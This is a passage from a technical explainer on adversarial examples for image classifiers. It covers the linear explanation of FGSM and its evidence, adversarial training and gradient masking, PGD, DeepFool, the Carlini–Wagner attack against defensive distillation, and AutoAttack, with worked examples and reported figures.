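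The perturbation exists only in the 32-bit numbers that enter the network. Goodfellow says in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that it is too small to change the 8-bit image used for publication. Feeding the published file to GoogLeNet would therefore give it the original panda image.

On the MNIST test set with ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On the CIFAR-10 test set with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

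The change to the digits is easy to see. A step of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels per pixel, nearly four times the average distortion of 0.065 that Szegedy and colleagues needed for their 200-unit network. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this size by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially record "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 step is hard to compare with either figure because preprocessing had given the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5. The MNIST results therefore show that the classifiers fail on digits people can read, and only the panda example shows a change that people can't see.

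FGSM is less reliable on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues report that it gives error rates of 63% to 69% for every step size from 2 to 32 grey levels, and that it usually succeeds less often than L-BFGS.

### A case with no approximation

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation that the limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s. With labels y of +1 and −1 and the score w · x + b, the model's loss is

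J = log(1 + exp(−y(w · x + b)))

The margin, y(w · x + b), is positive when the classifier is right. The loss rises as the margin falls, so the sign of the loss's gradient with respect to the input is −y sign(w). The same perturbation is therefore best for every 3, and its negative is best for every 7. Both reduce the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

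The classifier got 1.6% of the unaltered digits wrong. With ε = 0.25, its error rate rose to 99%, which means the margin was smaller than 0.25‖w‖₁ for 99% of the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues say that a person would not readily connect the pattern with 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin disagree because they think the weights look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7. They also consider these visible changes a poor model for what happens to photographs.

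### Evidence from the 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues first varied ε, moving a handwritten 4 forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction, and plotted the maxout network's ten raw scores. The scores followed long straight segments. The network recognised the 4 only in a narrow range around the original, and beyond that range each wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This contradicts the hypothesis of fine pockets, in which errors would appear and disappear as ε changed. The plot is weaker evidence that the scores are linear close to the original image, because much of the range it covers lies far from any real digit. Goodfellow describes a similar plot for a photograph of a car and specifies that the scores behave linearly far from the data.

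The next comparison used a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is non-linear. In its simplest form, its confidence in a class is exp(−β‖x − μ‖²), where x is the input image, μ is a learned centre and β sets how quickly confidence falls with distance. A linear score keeps rising as an image moves in the right direction, but an RBF network's confidence is high only near its centres. With ε = 0.25, the shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits. Its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, while its average confidence on unaltered digits was 60.6%.

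This supports the claim that linear responses produce confident mistakes, but it doesn't show that non-linearity prevents mistakes, because more than half of the labels were still wrong. A single straight step is a weak test of a strongly curved model, so a longer search might have found more errors. Attempts to build deeper networks from such units failed, because every version curved enough to resist attack had a high error rate on its training data.

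Goodfellow and colleagues also tested rival explanations. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging several networks should remove them. The researchers trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. Perturbations designed against the whole group still caused errors on 91.1% of the digits, and those designed against one member caused errors on 87.9%. Training a classifier to model the digits themselves might also be expected to make it more resistant to unnatural inputs, but a classifier trained this way had an error rate of 0.88% on ordinary digits and 97.5% on altered ones. These results rule out simple versions of the rival explanations, but they are also consistent with the classifiers sharing some weakness other than linearity.

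### Proofs for random networks

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved a version of the argument for networks with one hidden layer and random weights. They scale each input x to have length √n. For smooth activation functions, three quantities then have predictable sizes:

- the output is around 1 in size, and its sign determines the class;
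- the gradient of the output has a length of around 1;
- the curvature is at most about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Moving the input by a distance t changes the gradient by at most about t/√n, which is negligible when t is much smaller than √n. Over such distances the network is almost linear, and a step of length around 1 along the gradient is enough to reverse the sign of the output. The input has length √n, so this step becomes smaller relative to the input as n grows.

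ReLU networks, which replace negative numbers with zero, are harder to analyse because their gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Although these jumps make the networks non-smooth over very short distances, Bubeck and colleagues showed that the gradient is nearly constant over the longer distances that matter for an attack. They describe their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis.

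Their proof limits how wide the hidden layer can be. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed this limit and extended the result to deeper networks. The new proof also requires less linearity, since the network has to be nearly linear only along the gradient. All these theorems describe networks before training, so experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks behave the same way.

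### How linear are trained networks?

Some measurements fit the linear explanation well. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different methods and strengths of protection, then attacked them with repeated gradient steps. The average size of the input gradient predicted almost exactly how often the attack succeeded, regardless of the training method. They conclude that the vulnerability is largely first-order, meaning that the gradient at the original image accounts for most of it. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 grey levels, so this is evidence about very small perturbations.

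*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces maps of the decision boundary around randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures, in which the boundary looks roughly straight. A straight boundary is compatible with a linear score but doesn't require one, because the score can rise unevenly on either side of it. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) tests the linear hypothesis indirectly by removing the non-linear units from the later blocks of a network. This produced adversarial examples that were better at misleading other networks, which the paper presents as partial verification of the hypothesis.

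*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) challenges the linear explanation most directly. A network whose units replace negative numbers with zero is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off. The paper's algorithm, ExactLine, computes every point along a straight line through pixel space at which a unit switches, dividing the line exactly into linear pieces without sampling.

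They applied it to lines that run from a test picture to an FGSM version with a different label. The lines crossed many pieces, whereas each would consist of a single piece if the network were linear around the picture. They also divided the number of pieces per unit of length along each FGSM line by the number along a line in a random direction. For one set of ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. The adversarial direction was thus usually less linear than the random one, though not for about a quarter of the lines.

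The number of pieces is a poor measure of how much the network bends. A line with a thousand pieces of nearly equal slope is almost straight, and a perturbation that strongly affects the output could easily switch more units than random noise does. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the argument only needs the gradient to stay reasonably constant, so they compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradient in each piece of the line, weighting the pieces by length. The average difference was more than 250%, and they conclude that the linear approximation is poor over this distance.

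This evidence is stronger, but it concerns the whole gradient. The effect of a single step depends only on the slope along that step, which can stay the same even when the gradient changes greatly in other directions. This is also why the weaker condition in Montanari and Wu's proof matters.

Another way to test linearity is to compare one large step with several small ones. If the gradient kept its direction throughout the permitted region, both would end in the same place. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, made this comparison on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with a limit of 16 grey levels. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Two random directions in a space this large would have a similarity very close to 0, so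 the two kinds of perturbation are related, but their directions are mostly different.

They also compared the resulting losses and obtained a ratio of 19%. They write that one step gets "within 19%" of the best loss, but they treat a later fall to 7% as a sign of a worse approximation, so the figure must be the share of the best loss that one step achieves. By this measure, a linear approximation misses most of the loss achievable at 16 grey levels.

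The accuracies that Kurakin and colleagues report for the same architecture also fit poorly with strict linearity. Under the one-step attack that aims for the least likely label, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 30.8% with a step of 2 grey levels and to 27.2% with 8, but rose to 29.5% with 16. The rise suggests that some photographs left the region for their correct label and re-entered it at the larger step. This cannot happen in a purely linear classifier, because the region for each label is convex and a picture that leaves it along a straight line never returns.

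The linear explanation is partly right. Trained networks are not exactly linear, but many tiny input changes in the right direction do add up to a large change in the output, and the input gradient predicts the outcome well for changes of about one grey level. Over longer distances, the gradient still points in a harmful direction, which is why FGSM works as often as it does, but it is a poor guide to the worst perturbation.

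The claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear is much weaker. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in the input, so the more robust networks were also more linear. This is compatible with the formula εmn, since a perfectly linear classifier is hard to fool if its weights are small compared with its margins. Those weights set the classifier's slope, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' measurements also point to the size of the slope. The steepness of a network's response to small input changes therefore explains the failures better than its linearity does.

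### The first fast adversarial training

FGSM made it affordable to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with an average of the loss on a picture and the loss on its perturbed version:

J̃(θ, x, y) = αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

They used α = 0.5, which gives both terms equal weight, and on MNIST they used ε = 0.25. Every training step computes new perturbations against the current weights, so the network can't memorise a fixed set. But the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so the weight update treats each perturbation as fixed and doesn't account for how the attack will change when the weights do.

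For logistic regression, the worst-case loss has a simple form:

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b)))

The published formula has y in front of the whole expression, including ε‖w‖₁, which is correct only for y = 1. The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles the penalty in L1 weight decay. Weight decay adds its penalty to the loss permanently, whereas adversarial training puts the penalty inside the loss function, where it fades once the margin is well above ε‖w‖₁. L1 weight decay on a maxout network's first layer left more than 5% error on the training digits even with a coefficient of 0.0025, but adversarial training worked well with ε a hundred times larger.

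Adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on ordinary test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and chose when to stop training by its error on adversarial validation digits. The larger network averaged 0.782% error over five runs, compared with 1.14% without adversarial training. The best earlier method had reached about the same error, 0.79%.

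Resistance to attack improved much more, with the error rate on FGSM examples falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect. Adding or subtracting ε at random from each pixel left an error rate of 86.2%, and drawing each change uniformly between −ε and ε left 90.4%. As the calculation with random signs shows, random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely give the network a hard example to learn from.

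### What the training failed to stop

When the retrained network misclassified an FGSM example, its average confidence in the wrong label was still 81.4%. Its error rate was slightly higher on examples made against the original network (19.6%) than on those made against itself (17.9%). An attacker who can use a network's own gradient should do better than one who can't, so this small difference was weak evidence that the retrained network's gradient had become less reliable for finding adversarial examples.

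Kurakin and colleagues found the larger gap when they trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with one-step examples aimed at the least likely label. The table shows the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs and on photographs altered by at most 16 grey levels per pixel.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | One-step attack | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.4% | 29.5% | 0.7% |
| With one-step examples | 77.6% | 73.9% | 1.5% |

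The training nearly eliminated the damage from the one-step attack but gave almost no protection when the attacker took several small steps within the same limit. The same weakness exists on smaller problems. Bubeck and colleagues report that Madry and colleagues (2018) found networks trained on one-step attacks still vulnerable to multi-step attacks, and made networks more robust by training them on multi-step attacks.

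Kurakin and colleagues also found that FGSM can make a network seem more resistant than it is. The method uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and a network trained on many FGSM examples can learn to infer the label from the simple pattern the method adds, an effect they call label leaking. On ImageNet, a network trained and tested on FGSM examples was more accurate on altered photographs than on unaltered ones because of this effect. They also re-examined the MNIST network from 2014 and found at most 79 leaked labels out of 10,000, so label leaking explains little of the fall in error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. They recommend testing with one-step attacks that don't use the correct label.

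Tramèr and colleagues explained how a network can defeat one-step attacks without becoming robust. The training objective rewards a low loss at the point FGSM picks. The intended solution is to keep the loss low everywhere within the perturbation limit. But the network can also make its loss curve sharply near each training picture, so that the gradient there points towards a harmless perturbation, an effect called gradient masking.

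Their measurements on Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network match the second possibility. The similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, and one step achieved only 7% of the multi-step loss, down from 19%. The average gradient was larger than in the ordinary network (0.17 compared with 0.10), so the loss had not become flat.

If the gradient at the picture is misleading, an attacker can compute it on another network or at a nearby point. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 26.6% on one-step examples made with its own gradient, but 36.3% on those made with the gradient of Inception v4, an ordinary network. Tramèr and colleagues also designed an attack that takes a small random step before computing the gradient, to leave the area around the picture where the loss curves sharply. With the same total limit on the perturbation,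 it caused considerably more errors than FGSM, even on networks without adversarial training. For training, they proposed adding perturbations made on other networks with fixed weights, because the network being trained can't weaken those by changing the shape of its own loss.

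## Repeated steps and more exact searches for the smallest change

A single gradient step is cheap, but it misses most of the loss an attacker can reach, and it makes no attempt to find the smallest harmful change. Later methods correct one fault or the other. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort them into two families. A fixed-budget attack looks for the greatest loss within a limit ε:

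maximise J(θ, x + r, y) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) ≠ y and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

A perfect minimum-norm attack would also give the robust accuracy at every limit ε, since that accuracy is the share of images whose smallest harmful perturbation is larger than ε. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for each limit.

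### Many small steps within a limit

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the gradient-sign step many times with a small step size α. Starting from x₀ = x, they computed

xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵢ, y)))

The clip function keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and inside the valid range. With ε = 8 grey levels, a value that starts at 100 stays between 92 and 108, and one that starts at 252 stays between 244 and 255. Each step uses a new gradient, so the path can follow curves in the loss.

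"Adversarial examples in the physical world" sets the step size α to 1 grey level and takes 10 steps when the limit ε is 8 and 20 steps when it is 16. A pixel value can therefore reach its limit with a few steps to spare. A targeted version instead reduces the loss for the least likely label.

On ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, larger single steps reduced Inception v3's accuracy little further until ε, the limit on the change to each pixel, passed 32 grey levels. By ε = 128, people could no longer recognise the pictures. Repeated untargeted steps reduced accuracy more than a single step when ε was below about 48. Repeated steps towards the least likely label made the network misclassify most pictures even when ε was small.

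### Printing and photographing the pictures

These attacks assume that the attacker can give the network exact pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues tested what happens when the network receives photographs of the pictures instead. They printed original and altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor light, and cropped the pictures out automatically. They used 102 randomly chosen pictures for each setting. The last column of the table shows the share of successful adversarial examples that the network labelled correctly again after printing and photographing.

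| Attack (ε = 16 grey levels) | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of original prints | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Repeated steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps, least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-label attack was the strongest on the digital image files but the weakest once the images were printed and photographed. The network also misclassified 20% to 29% of the photographs of unmodified images, so the attack lowered accuracy on photographs by only 11 percentage points. At ε = 4 it lowered accuracy by one point, which is too small a difference to detect with 102 pictures.

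The difference was larger when Kurakin and colleagues selected pictures that the network classified correctly before the change and misclassified with at least 80% confidence afterwards. Accuracy on the photographs was 5.1% with one-step perturbations of 16 grey levels, but 87.5% with the least-likely-label attack. They suggest that repeated steps produce finely matched pixel values, which printing disturbs. Tests with simulated distortions are consistent with this. Changes in brightness and contrast undid few attacks of any kind, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of those made with repeated steps.

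*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that the camera in this experiment faced the page almost squarely, and that nobody tested rotation, zoom or whether a photograph received a label chosen in advance. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with limits of 2 to 16 grey levels, but found that printing destroyed both ordinary one-step perturbations and those from repeated steps. When the attack computed its loss from the network's predictions on the printed and photographed picture, accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases. Small perturbations can therefore survive printing and photographing, but an attacker who wants them to do so reliably has to account for the printer and camera when computing them.

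### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined attack and defence in one problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted r of J(θ, x + r, y) ]

The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimum is training against it. If the loss at the inner maximum is small enough, no permitted perturbation can change the label. For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

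xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Despite its name, projected gradient descent increases the loss here. The projection Π replaces a point outside the permitted region with the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ limit, the projection clips each value separately, exactly as in the method of Kurakin and colleagues. For an L2 limit, it shrinks the whole perturbation. For example, if r has length 10 and the limit is 5, the projection halves every entry. An attack with an L2 limit also normally steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs.

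PGD's main addition is to start at a random point within the limit. An attacker can run it from many such points and keep the result that is worst for the network. This helps when the gradient at the original picture is misleading, as it was in the networks that had learned to defeat one-step attacks.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether this search gets stuck at poor solutions, since the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. For each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts. The peaks they reached were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, but their heights were very similar, and no run found an exceptionally high one. Some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original picture, so a linear approximation there would have predicted a lower loss.

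From this they conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist every attack that uses only gradients. They acknowledged that an isolated point with higher loss could still exist where gradient methods rarely find it.

They then trained networks on PGD examples, made with 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of size 2 grey levels on CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy of these networks under attack.

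| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One gradient-sign step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the training settings | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Stronger PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

The MNIST results somewhat weaken the claim that all starts are equally good. Increasing the number of starts from one to 20, with 40 steps each, lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. Small differences in the height of the peaks evidently determine whether the model still classifies some digits correctly.

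Training the CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures, since the same architecture reached 95.2% when trained on unaltered pictures instead. Network size also mattered, as very small networks trained on PGD examples gave every picture the same label.

Mądry and colleagues also point out that a test is inadequate if a classifier scores better than guessing when the attacker may change every value by 0.5 or more. Such an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. One earlier evaluation, which used only the one-step method, reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

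### DeepFool and the distance to a plane

*DeepFool* belongs to the minimum-norm family. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start with a linear classifier for two classes, whose label depends on the sign of the score S(x) = w · x + b. Its decision boundary is the plane where S is zero (a line if the picture has only two values). To reach it from x, a perturbation must satisfy

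w · r = −S(x)

The product w · r can't be larger in size than ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, and it reaches that size only when r is parallel to w. The shortest perturbation is therefore

r = −S(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

and its length is |S(x)| / ‖w‖₂, the distance from x to the plane.

Suppose w = (3, 4) and the score is 10. The length of w is 5, so the distance is 10/5 = 2. The step is −(10/25) × (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2 and changes the score by 3 × (−1.2) + 4 × (−1.6) = −10. Under the L∞ measure, the best step lowers both values by 10/(3 + 4) ≈ 1.43. Its largest change is smaller than the first step's (1.43 instead of 1.6), but its L2 length is slightly greater, at about 2.02.

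For a deep network, the algorithm replaces the score with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the plane where that approximation is zero, and computes a new approximation there. These repeated steps are Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The algorithm stops when the label changes. Because the steps often converge on the boundary, where the classes tie, the algorithm lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

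With many classes, there is one boundary between the current label and each alternative k. Let Dₖ be the current label's lead over class k, and let vₖ be the gradient of class k's score minus the gradient of the current label's score. The approximate distance to that boundary is

dₖ = Dₖ / ‖vₖ‖₂

DeepFool moves towards the closest boundary by adding Dₖvₖ / ‖vₖ‖₂² to the picture. The class with the closest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class that trails the top score by 2, with a gradient difference of length 0.5, has a boundary 2 / 0.5 = 4 away, while a class that trails by 6, with a gradient difference of length 3, has a boundary 6 / 3 = 2 away.

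DeepFool's result is exact for a linear classifier but not for a curved one. Suppose that the score along the path is 10 − 4t − t² after a distance t. Extrapolating from the initial slope of −4 gives a step of 2.5, but the score reaches zero at 1.74. DeepFool would take the full step and then stop because the label had changed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation, and they call it greedy because it always moves toward the boundary it estimates to be closest at each step.

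They compared it with the L-BFGS search and the gradient-sign method. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbation as a percentage of the picture's L2 length, with the time per picture in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS search | Gradient-sign method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% (0.11 s) | 25% (over 4 s) | 100% (0.02 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11% (0.05 s) | 12% (over 2 s) | 39% (0.01 s) |
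| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% (1.1 s) | 2.4% (over 50 s) | 12% (0.18 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% (0.22 s) | 3.9% (over 7 s) | 13% (0.05 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% (0.51 s) | not tested | 3.5% (0.05 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% (0.80 s) | not tested | 4.7% (0.08 s) |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations, which explains its speed advantage over L-BFGS. The perturbations were slightly smaller as well.

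The comparison with the gradient-sign method is less fair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε for all images, just large enough to mislead the network on 90% of them, so the method changed images near a decision boundary far more than necessary. They also measured the changes in the L2 norm, although the gradient-sign method limits the L∞ norm. When they adapted DeepFool to the L∞ norm and used that norm for the comparison, the gap on the four smaller networks shrank to a factor of about two or three.

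Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained the networks for five more rounds on examples from each method. Training on DeepFool examples increased the distance to the boundary by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for Network in Network. Training on gradient-sign examples sometimes reduced that distance, and it increased Network in Network's error on ordinary pictures from 11.5% to 21.2%. They attribute this to perturbations so large that some altered digits actually looked like another digit. Making DeepFool's perturbations two or three times larger also reduced the benefit of training on them.

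### The Carlini–Wagner method

DeepFool was the better of the two quick methods, but Carlini and Wagner soon showed that much smaller perturbations existed. They returned to the targeted problem of the 2013 search and replaced the cross-entropy loss with a margin between raw scores. For a target class t, they solve

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c · M(x + r)

where M(x′) = max( max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − z_t, −κ )

The inner maximum is the highest score among the other classes. If that score is 9 and the target's is 2, M is 7. When κ = 0, M reaches zero as soon as the target's score matches the highest other score, and after that the optimiser can lower the objective only by making r smaller. Cross-entropy would keep falling as the model became more confident in the target. A positive κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ, which gives a larger perturbation and a more confident mistake.

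They chose this objective after testing seven candidates on 1,000 MNIST cases. With random targets, the margin objective produced changes with an average L2 length of 3.47, compared with 4.35 for cross-entropy. Three objectives based on the softmax confidences produced the target label in only 44% to 55% of cases.

Confidences are hard to optimise because they are almost flat at first, which is also why Biggio and colleagues' descent stalled. The optimiser does not move until c is very large, and once the confidence starts to grow, the same c makes the confidence term outweigh the penalty on size. Carlini and Wagner measured an average c of about a million for one of these objectives. They explain the poor results of cross-entropy in the same way, but the explanation fits less well there, since cross-entropy largely avoids this flatness.

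Raw scores change more evenly. The target class's raw score rose almost linearly along straight lines from 1,000 test pictures to their adversarial examples, with a correlation above 0.9 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This supports the linear explanation over short distances, at least along the directions a good attack finds.

The second change concerns the requirement that every value stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each value of the altered picture as

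x + r = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and search over w instead of r. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid picture. A value of 0.5 corresponds to w = 0, and 0.9 corresponds to w = 1.10. The search then has no constraints, so it can use Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks that has no built-in way to handle limits. In the MNIST test this mattered less than the objective: simply clipping the picture after each step gave an average length of 3.41, about the same.

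Finally, the method searches for the smallest c that succeeds, since c here multiplies the loss rather than the size of the perturbation. On MNIST, the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1, and it always worked with c above 1 but made perturbations larger than necessary. When comparing objectives, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimiser steps each, although 1,000 steps usually came close to the final answer. The finished attack also starts from several random points near the picture to avoid poor local solutions.

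The table gives the average L2 lengths on ordinary networks. DeepFool accepts any wrong label, so the fair comparison is with the easiest target.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Carlini–Wagner, easiest target | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Carlini–Wagner, random target | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Carlini–Wagner, hardest target | 2.60 | 0.51 | 2.22 |

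DeepFool's perturbations were thus 1.6 to 5 times longer than necessary. The ImageNet pictures had 299 × 299 × 3 values, so a length of 0.96 is less than half a grey level per value on average. Rounding to whole grey levels can undo such a small change. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded each picture and checked whether the attack still worked. If it didn't, they adjusted single values until it did, and this repair always succeeded.

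Carlini and Wagner built a separate version for the L∞ size, because the slope of that measure affects only the largest entry. While the optimiser reduces one entry, another can grow past it, and the optimiser can alternate between the two indefinitely. They instead penalised every entry above a threshold τ and lowered τ by a tenth each time all entries fit below it. The gain over repeated gradient-sign steps was small. With random targets on CIFAR-10, the average size was 0.013, compared with 0.014 for the repeated steps. For the easiest CIFAR-10 target, the repeated steps did better (0.0078 against 0.0092), so Carlini and Wagner's statement that their attacks are never worse is slightly too strong. A single gradient-sign step reached a random ImageNet target in only 2% of cases.

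### Why distilled networks seemed safe

The main purpose of the Carlini–Wagner method was to test a defence called defensive distillation. It divides every raw score by a temperature T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100, and records its confidences for every training picture. A second network with the same architecture then learns to reproduce those confidences at the same temperature. After training, the second network runs at T = 1.

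In the original tests, an attack that changes only a few pixels succeeded 95% of the time without defensive distillation and 0.5% of the time with it. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the gradient-sign method.

It did so by removing the gradient. To produce confident outputs at T = 100, the network has to learn raw scores about 100 times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the ten scores and found an average of 482, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. At T = 1, scores this large push the softmax outputs very close to 0 or 1. If the correct class leads by 500, every other confidence is around e⁻⁵⁰⁰, far below the smallest positive value a 32-bit number can represent, about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores a confidence of exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the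 rest. The gradient of the loss is then exactly zero, so its sign gives no direction for a step.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first got around this by shrinking the scores before the softmax and making two other small changes to an existing attack. The modified attack made the classifier assign the attacker's chosen label to 96.4% of MNIST images.

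The logit-margin objective avoids the problem because it never uses the softmax. Multiplying all the scores by 100 also multiplies M by 100, and the search settles on a smaller c. Carlini and Wagner reached every target on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. With random targets, the average L2 length of the change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. The success rates support this, but the increase of about 80% in length on CIFAR-10 does indicate some protection.

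Dividing the scores by T restores the gradient, and this was enough to make the L-BFGS search work again, but the gradient-sign method still failed. Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why. However, this failure was never good evidence of robustness, because a single gradient-sign step was already unreliable for targeted attacks, reaching a random target on the ordinary MNIST network only 42% of the time.

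### AutoAttack

Distillation was one of many defences that looked robust only because they were tested with weak attacks. PGD became the usual test after 2017, but it can also overestimate robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of these failures to PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

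Auto-PGD, a version of PGD, chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far.

They also introduced a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio:

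DLR = −(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For a correctly classified picture with scores of 10, 7 and 5, this gives −(10 − 7)/(10 − 5) = −0.6. Scores of 1,000, 700 and 500 give the same value, so a network can't weaken this loss by inflating its scores as a distilled network does.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts a picture as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with a targeted form of the new loss. The third, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack that uses a linear approximation of the boundary, as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries. The settings are the same for every network, so a researcher can't make a defence look better by tuning the attack badly.

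Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test 49 networks from published defence papers. All but one had a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, which suggests that PGD had been a reasonable test of a network trained against it.

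Two other CIFAR-10 defences show why a combination of attacks works better than any single one. On a network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss and to 41.16% with the DLR loss. On a network by Xiao and colleagues (2020), FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, well below the accuracy under either version of PGD. Square Attack is a black-box search and should not beat an attack that uses the network's weights, so this result is a sign that the gradients are misleading.

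Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. Researchers still use it as this minimum test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for one-step attacks, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and a Carlini–Wagner attack, but describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test. In such lists, "C&W" usually means a PGD-style attack that uses the margin loss within a fixed L∞ limit, rather than the minimum-norm search of 2016.

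### Present robust accuracy

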